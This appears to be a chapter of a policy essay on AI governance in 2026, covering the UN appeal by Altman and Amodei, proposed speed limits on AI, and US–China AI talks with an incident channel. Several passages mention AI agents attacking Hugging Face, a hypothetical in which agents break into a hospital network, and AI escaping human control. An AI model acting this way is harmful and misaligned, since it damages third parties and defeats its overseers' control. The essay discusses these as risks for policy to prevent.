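The appeal to the UN can look like proof that the two companies put their missions to benefit all humanity above loyalty to the government. Altman and Amodei contradicted the President in front of foreign ministers one day after his speech. Amodei did so after Trump named him in a post about criminal power, and while an appeals court was considering whether to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. He had more to lose than Altman, whom reporters still expected at a state dinner Trump was about to host.

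Altman and Amodei also asked for common tests and prompt incident reports, which would help people abroad. Foreign governments now learn about a dangerous American model when a company or the U.S. government chooses to tell them. Under the proposal, a government in Kenya or Peru would have better information and perhaps some influence over the standards. The companies' data-center deals and chip policies had offered other countries access or income, but little say in decisions.

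The executives did not reject American leadership. Amodei wrote that companies could coordinate their pace "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and the second step he proposed includes only companies in democracies. He disagreed with Trump mainly about how to lead safely, so the appeal is better evidence of courage in disagreeing with the President than of indifference to national advantage.

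His phrase about commercial advantage also supports a more cynical reading. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. It had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. A slower race could preserve Anthropic's lead, and strict rules could burden smaller rivals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted such accusations in June. Talk of dangerous power can also impress investors, and Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic believed it had the best safety record in the industry.

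OpenAI had its own reasons to agree with Amodei. Its agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack, so it needed to repair its reputation, and agreeing was an easy way to start.

Self-interest does not explain everything. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would probably not invite outsiders into its offices and let them publish what they find. It would also be unlikely to provoke a President who had already driven away some of its customers. Anthropic had held back Mythos in April, and OpenAI had paused training in July. These actions are better evidence of the companies' motives than speeches are, although OpenAI's pause followed an embarrassing failure and Anthropic still sold other models.

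Outsiders could tell the two motives apart by seeing whether a company delays a valuable model when no rival does. Altman told the Council that OpenAI had slowed down alone before and would do so again, and Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary". Neither gave the Council a date, a threshold or the name of a model his company would hold back. The companies had just released new models. This does not prove bad faith, because Amodei had never proposed halting releases, but outsiders cannot know whether those models came out later than they otherwise would have.

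Even if both men were sincere, they might still be the wrong people to write the rules. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argues that Trump was foolish to say AI needs no regulation, but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design the solution. Altman said something similar at the UN: "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone." He wanted governments accountable to their people to shape those decisions, but he disagreed with the one the elected American government had just made.

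Six days after the session, Trump, who had called Amodei's fears a hoax, signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, so it gave him a little of what he wanted.

### Speed limits and the quarrel over human control

Amodei became more specific in November. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed five elements for a federal law:

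- risk assessments
- testing and audits
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development
- broader measures to pace the frontier

He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and taken first steps toward following the other principles voluntarily. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wanted Washington to keep its export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

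A public dispute followed over whether people should ever hand decisions to AI. On 25 November Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should eventually give superintelligent systems some decision-making power. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and wrote that he had constantly argued for legitimate democratic control of AI. Axios stood by its report.

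The dispute was partly about words. Amodei distinguished between completing a task and governing a society. Someone who lets an AI drive a car hands over many decisions, some of them matters of life and death, but can still vote on the traffic laws. Lovely (2026) objected in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody had voted for companies to build machines that could replace people. He also cited an old Anthropic slide that came out in a lawsuit and described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", though one old slide is poor evidence of the company's present plans. His main objection applies equally to OpenAI and Meta, which are trying to build similar systems.

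On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's own plan. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This is a stronger statement than the one Altman made at the UN, but the plan's effect depends on who sets the limits and how they measure ability.

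A limit based on a single score would be weak, because a company could keep a model just within it and still train the model to be much better at hacking. A workable limit would probably need several measures, including direct tests of dangerous abilities.

Such an agreement would raise the antitrust problem again. Lawyers for the subscribers who sued in September could describe a numerical limit as a more precise version of the agreement they already allege. The companies would have a much better defense if Congress wrote the limits into law.

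## US–China talks and the position of other countries

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that he rejected global rules for AI. Three days later, at the end of a state visit by China's president, Xi Jinping, the two governments announced a dialogue about AI's risks and a channel for AI incidents. The administration will therefore negotiate about AI only on narrow subjects and directly with its main rival, and it refuses to let an international body write rules. Other countries have to work out whether a US–China agreement makes them safer, and what they can do on their own.

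### American policy in international forums

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's position at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and he urged European governments not to regulate American companies too tightly. He also warned that working with authoritarian governments meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

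About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain said the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. Vance, by contrast, wanted the summit to do less. Three weeks after Trump took office, Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" because governments had not treated the risks as urgent, a complaint closer to Britain's than to Vance's.

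The diplomacy chapter of the July 2025 AI Action Plan covers exports, chip controls, and Chinese influence in international bodies. The President's advisers complained that groups such as the UN and the G20 had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition. The complaint about facial recognition had some basis. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were proposing such standards at the UN's telecommunications agency, whose standards many African and Asian countries adopt. The advisers wanted American officials to use their seats in these bodies to argue for rules that favor innovation and American values, and did not recommend withdrawing.

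In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two new bodies for AI:

- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who write an annual summary of research on AI's risks and benefits. They may not tell governments what to do.
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss AI policy, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

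Neither the UN's scientific panel on AI nor its Global Dialogue on AI Governance can bind a government, but the US administration objected. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favor, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

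This criticism is weak when aimed at 40 people summarizing research, but it makes more sense as a worry about what their work might lead to. The UN's climate panel also only reviews research, but governments use its reports to negotiate climate agreements. Trump has compared warnings about AI with warnings about global warming. The United States did endorse the voluntary declaration at the Delhi summit that same month. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States later asked the G20, which it chairs in 2026, not to govern AI.

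### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

Trump and Xi had already discussed AI in Beijing in May without signing anything (Stan, 2026). A more positive commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries. On 21 July Reuters reported plans for an official AI dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026).

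Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did much of the preparation. At trade talks the weekend before Xi's visit, the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the discussions as candid and constructive. Because of these discussions, both governments called the planned November meeting the "next exchange".

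The White House published its account of the September agreement as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted the two side by side.

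| Subject | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A two-way communication channel for "SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement; "AI" throughout |

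The accounts agree on all practical points but differ on the name. This is a little embarrassing for the White House, since a government that had agreed to a new term would probably have used it the next day. The disagreement could matter later if one side argues that a failure in an ordinary AI system is not a "super intelligence" incident and so requires no warning.

Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what the two sides would tell each other. The two governments also appear to disagree about whether the dialogue should lead to global rules. Kratsios wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But in October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according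 to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that some experts valued the working groups because they could stop problems from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw an effort to make stable relations depend less on the two leaders personally. That would help if an AI accident happened while the leaders were on bad terms.

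### What the Shenzhen meeting added

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips three days earlier.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the meeting. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's security risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump again opposed global regulation of AI at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting the same day.

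Bessent made the most important claim the next day, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua did not report this in its account of the meeting. Xi's general remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's claim, but it is not a promise about weapons. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

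If Bessent is right, the understanding is broader than the one President Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the word "involved" is loose enough to include an officer who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute. And a single strike by a drone that chooses its own target may not count as a major operation.

The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic that year after the company refused to allow fully autonomous weapons. The department objected to a supplier setting the limit, so the President could consistently discuss one with Xi. But his discussion undercuts any suggestion that such a limit must weaken the country. Anthropic's limit was stricter than the one he discussed, since it was not confined to major operations.

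There is much less evidence for the reported "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish them for AI safety but listed none. It also reported that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it. Neither the Xinhua account nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentions guardrails. The phrase may loosely describe the military understanding or something an official told reporters. Until one of the governments publishes a text, it is safer to assume that the Shenzhen meeting produced no new safety rules beyond what Bessent described.

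It is also unclear whether the two countries held the dialogue in November as planned. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent said on 11 November that they had launched it. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming. Neither government appears to have announced a session by early December. They might count the conversation in Shenzhen as the November exchange, or might have met privately. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

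### What an incident channel can do

Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its own country's models causes a serious incident, according to EconoTimes. Suppose that OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese hospital network in July 2026, instead of Hugging Face. A warning would then have to pass through four steps:

1. OpenAI notices the attack and traces it to its own agents.
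2. It tells the US government, which decides whether to inform Beijing.
3. American officials send a warning, ideally with details that help the hospital stop the agents.
4. Chinese officials decide whether they believe it and alert the hospital.

The main benefit of a warning is that Beijing would be less likely to mistake the accident for a deliberate American attack and retaliate. But the US government might not know about the accident, because federal law does not generally require AI developers to report such incidents. Agents can also do a lot of damage in the hours that officials spend drafting a message. Chinese officials would want proof, such as records of what the agents did, because a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. Those records might reveal secrets about an American model.

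The Chinese government might not answer a call from Washington. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Berkowitz writes that some commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That hotline, which the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963, was actually a teletype link that carried written messages. It was useful for explaining actions that the other side could misread. In June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying toward the ship were going to help the crew.

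The hotline did not limit any weapons. Later agreements did more:

| Arrangement | Carries warnings | Defines what to report | Limits weapons or AI | Provides for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | Yes | No | No | No |
| 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents | Yes | Yes, for example an unexplained incident that could set off a nuclear weapon | No | No |
| 1972 arms control agreements | Not their main purpose | No | Yes | Yes, mainly by satellite |
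| 2026 US–China AI channel | Yes, once it works | Not publicly | No | No |

The AI channel is less developed on paper than the hotline was. The 1963 agreement specified the equipment and the cable route, but nobody has said publicly who will staff the AI channel or what should happen after an alert. The obvious next step is to define what counts as an incident, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1971. For example, each government could promise to report any AI system that is out of its developer's control and can reach computers in the other country.

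Limits would be much harder. The United States could count Soviet missile silos by satellite, and it can find large data centers the same way, but it cannot see what a company is training inside one. The first limits on long-range missiles also came nine years after the hotline. A similar delay would push limits on AI to 2035, when AI could be so much more capable that they would come too late.

### Did company executives shape the talks?

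No public evidence shows that company executives influenced what the two governments agreed, though several had opportunities to try. Musk traveled to Beijing with Trump in May, and Stan reported before the September visit that Altman, Jensen Huang and Tim Cook of Apple were due at the state dinner for Xi. A dinner invitation shows access to the President, but it doesn't show that guests discussed incident channels.

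On 23 September Altman asked the Security Council for prompt incident reports and secure channels for sharing threats, and two days later the White House announced an incident channel. The idea cannot have come from his speech, because Reuters had reported the planned dialogue in July and Bessent's team had raised the alert system with Chinese officials before Altman spoke. Altman or Amodei could have suggested it privately, or the Hugging Face attack could have persuaded officials without any lobbying. Records of Altman's and Amodei's meetings with Bessent would help to settle this.

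Huang had the clearest commercial interest in good relations with China. If he used his access to ask for permission to sell better chips there, he did not get it. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, because Trump had taken a "very firm line". He also said Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

Whatever their part in the negotiations, the companies will greatly affect whether the channel works, because they will usually be the first to know when one of their models has done something dangerous.

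### What other countries can do

Leaders of more than 20 countries, mostly European, called for binding safety measures. These countries can act without the United States and China because they control access to their own markets. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks if they want to sell in Europe. A company may apply the same safeguards everywhere, which would also benefit people outside Europe, such as those in Peru. It may also delay its European release or ask Washington to press for weaker rules.

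Market rules have less effect on military models and on models that developers use only internally. A US–China agreement would need to cover these systems, among others.

President Emmanuel Macron of France has proposed a different response, in which countries jointly build an open model. Anyone could download it and run it on their own computers, so no American official could switch it off, as the Commerce Department effectively did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Smaller countries could also adapt it to their languages. But its builders would probably need American chips, and thus American export licenses. They also couldn't recall the model if it turned out to help people build weapons, and releasing it would not make anyone else's AI safer.

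EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. According to Xinhua, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven large computing centers for about €30 billion and needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. If Europe raised the full amount, it would have a stronger position in any negotiation, but it would also become another competitor. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more competitors usually mean more danger.

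Britain plans to seek a single set of global standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 is a sensible place to try, because its members include the United States, China, India, Brazil and the African Union. However, it works by consensus, so Trump can block any statement he dislikes. Britain's best chance is probably to begin with technical standards, such as how to measure a model's hacking ability, and avoid calling them governance. Britain needs the standards less than most countries do, because Washington briefs it privately, as it did about the weaknesses in internet cryptography.

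Poorer countries can also turn to China. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that this success had frightened Washington into asking for talks. They had an obvious reason to say so, and fear of an AI accident would explain the talks at least as well. But competition between the two powers gives smaller countries some bargaining power.

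When a reporter asked in September whether the dialogue with Washington was enough for global governance, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that the UN should be the main channel. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quoted him as wanting a "fair and equitable" global system. This position appeals to countries that are not part of the talks, and China gives up little by taking it while the United States blocks binding UN rules. China would give better evidence of sincerity by letting outside inspectors examine its own frontier models.

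### A deal for two or a deal for everyone

Supporters of starting with US–China talks can point out that American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could reduce much of the danger, while one among 190 other countries might reduce very little. Two governments can also negotiate faster than a large group. Regular contact could ease the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described by giving each side more reason to expect restraint from the other.

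The nuclear precedent partly supports them. Six weeks after the hotline agreement, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. They opened it to all countries, and more than 100 joined. People everywhere were exposed to less radioactive fallout, including those whose governments had no part in drafting it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and required its other members to do without them. In return, the five promised to pursue disarmament, and other members have complained ever since that the five did not keep that promise. A US–China agreement on AI could draw similar complaints if it protected the two countries' lead and kept the best models from everyone else.

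Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live in neither country, and China's citizens cannot vote out the government that negotiates for them. Trump and Xi also discuss many issues besides AI when they meet. Xinhua reported that in Shenzhen, Xi raised Taiwan right after AI, and that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. American presidents have often said this, and nothing suggests that Trump said it in exchange for anything on AI. But people in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could reasonably worry about what the two men might trade in a future meeting.

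These objections are a reason to widen the talks rather than stop them. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union did not disclose it for two days, until a Swedish power plant detected the radiation. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to warn others promptly if radiation from an accident there could reach them. The United States and China both belong to it.

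A similar convention for AI would set no limits on American models and create no regulator, so Kratsios's objection to global governance would hardly apply. If an American or Chinese system escaped control and got into hospital computers around the world, Kenya would be entitled to the same warning as China or the United States, but it would still have no say in how either country builds AI.
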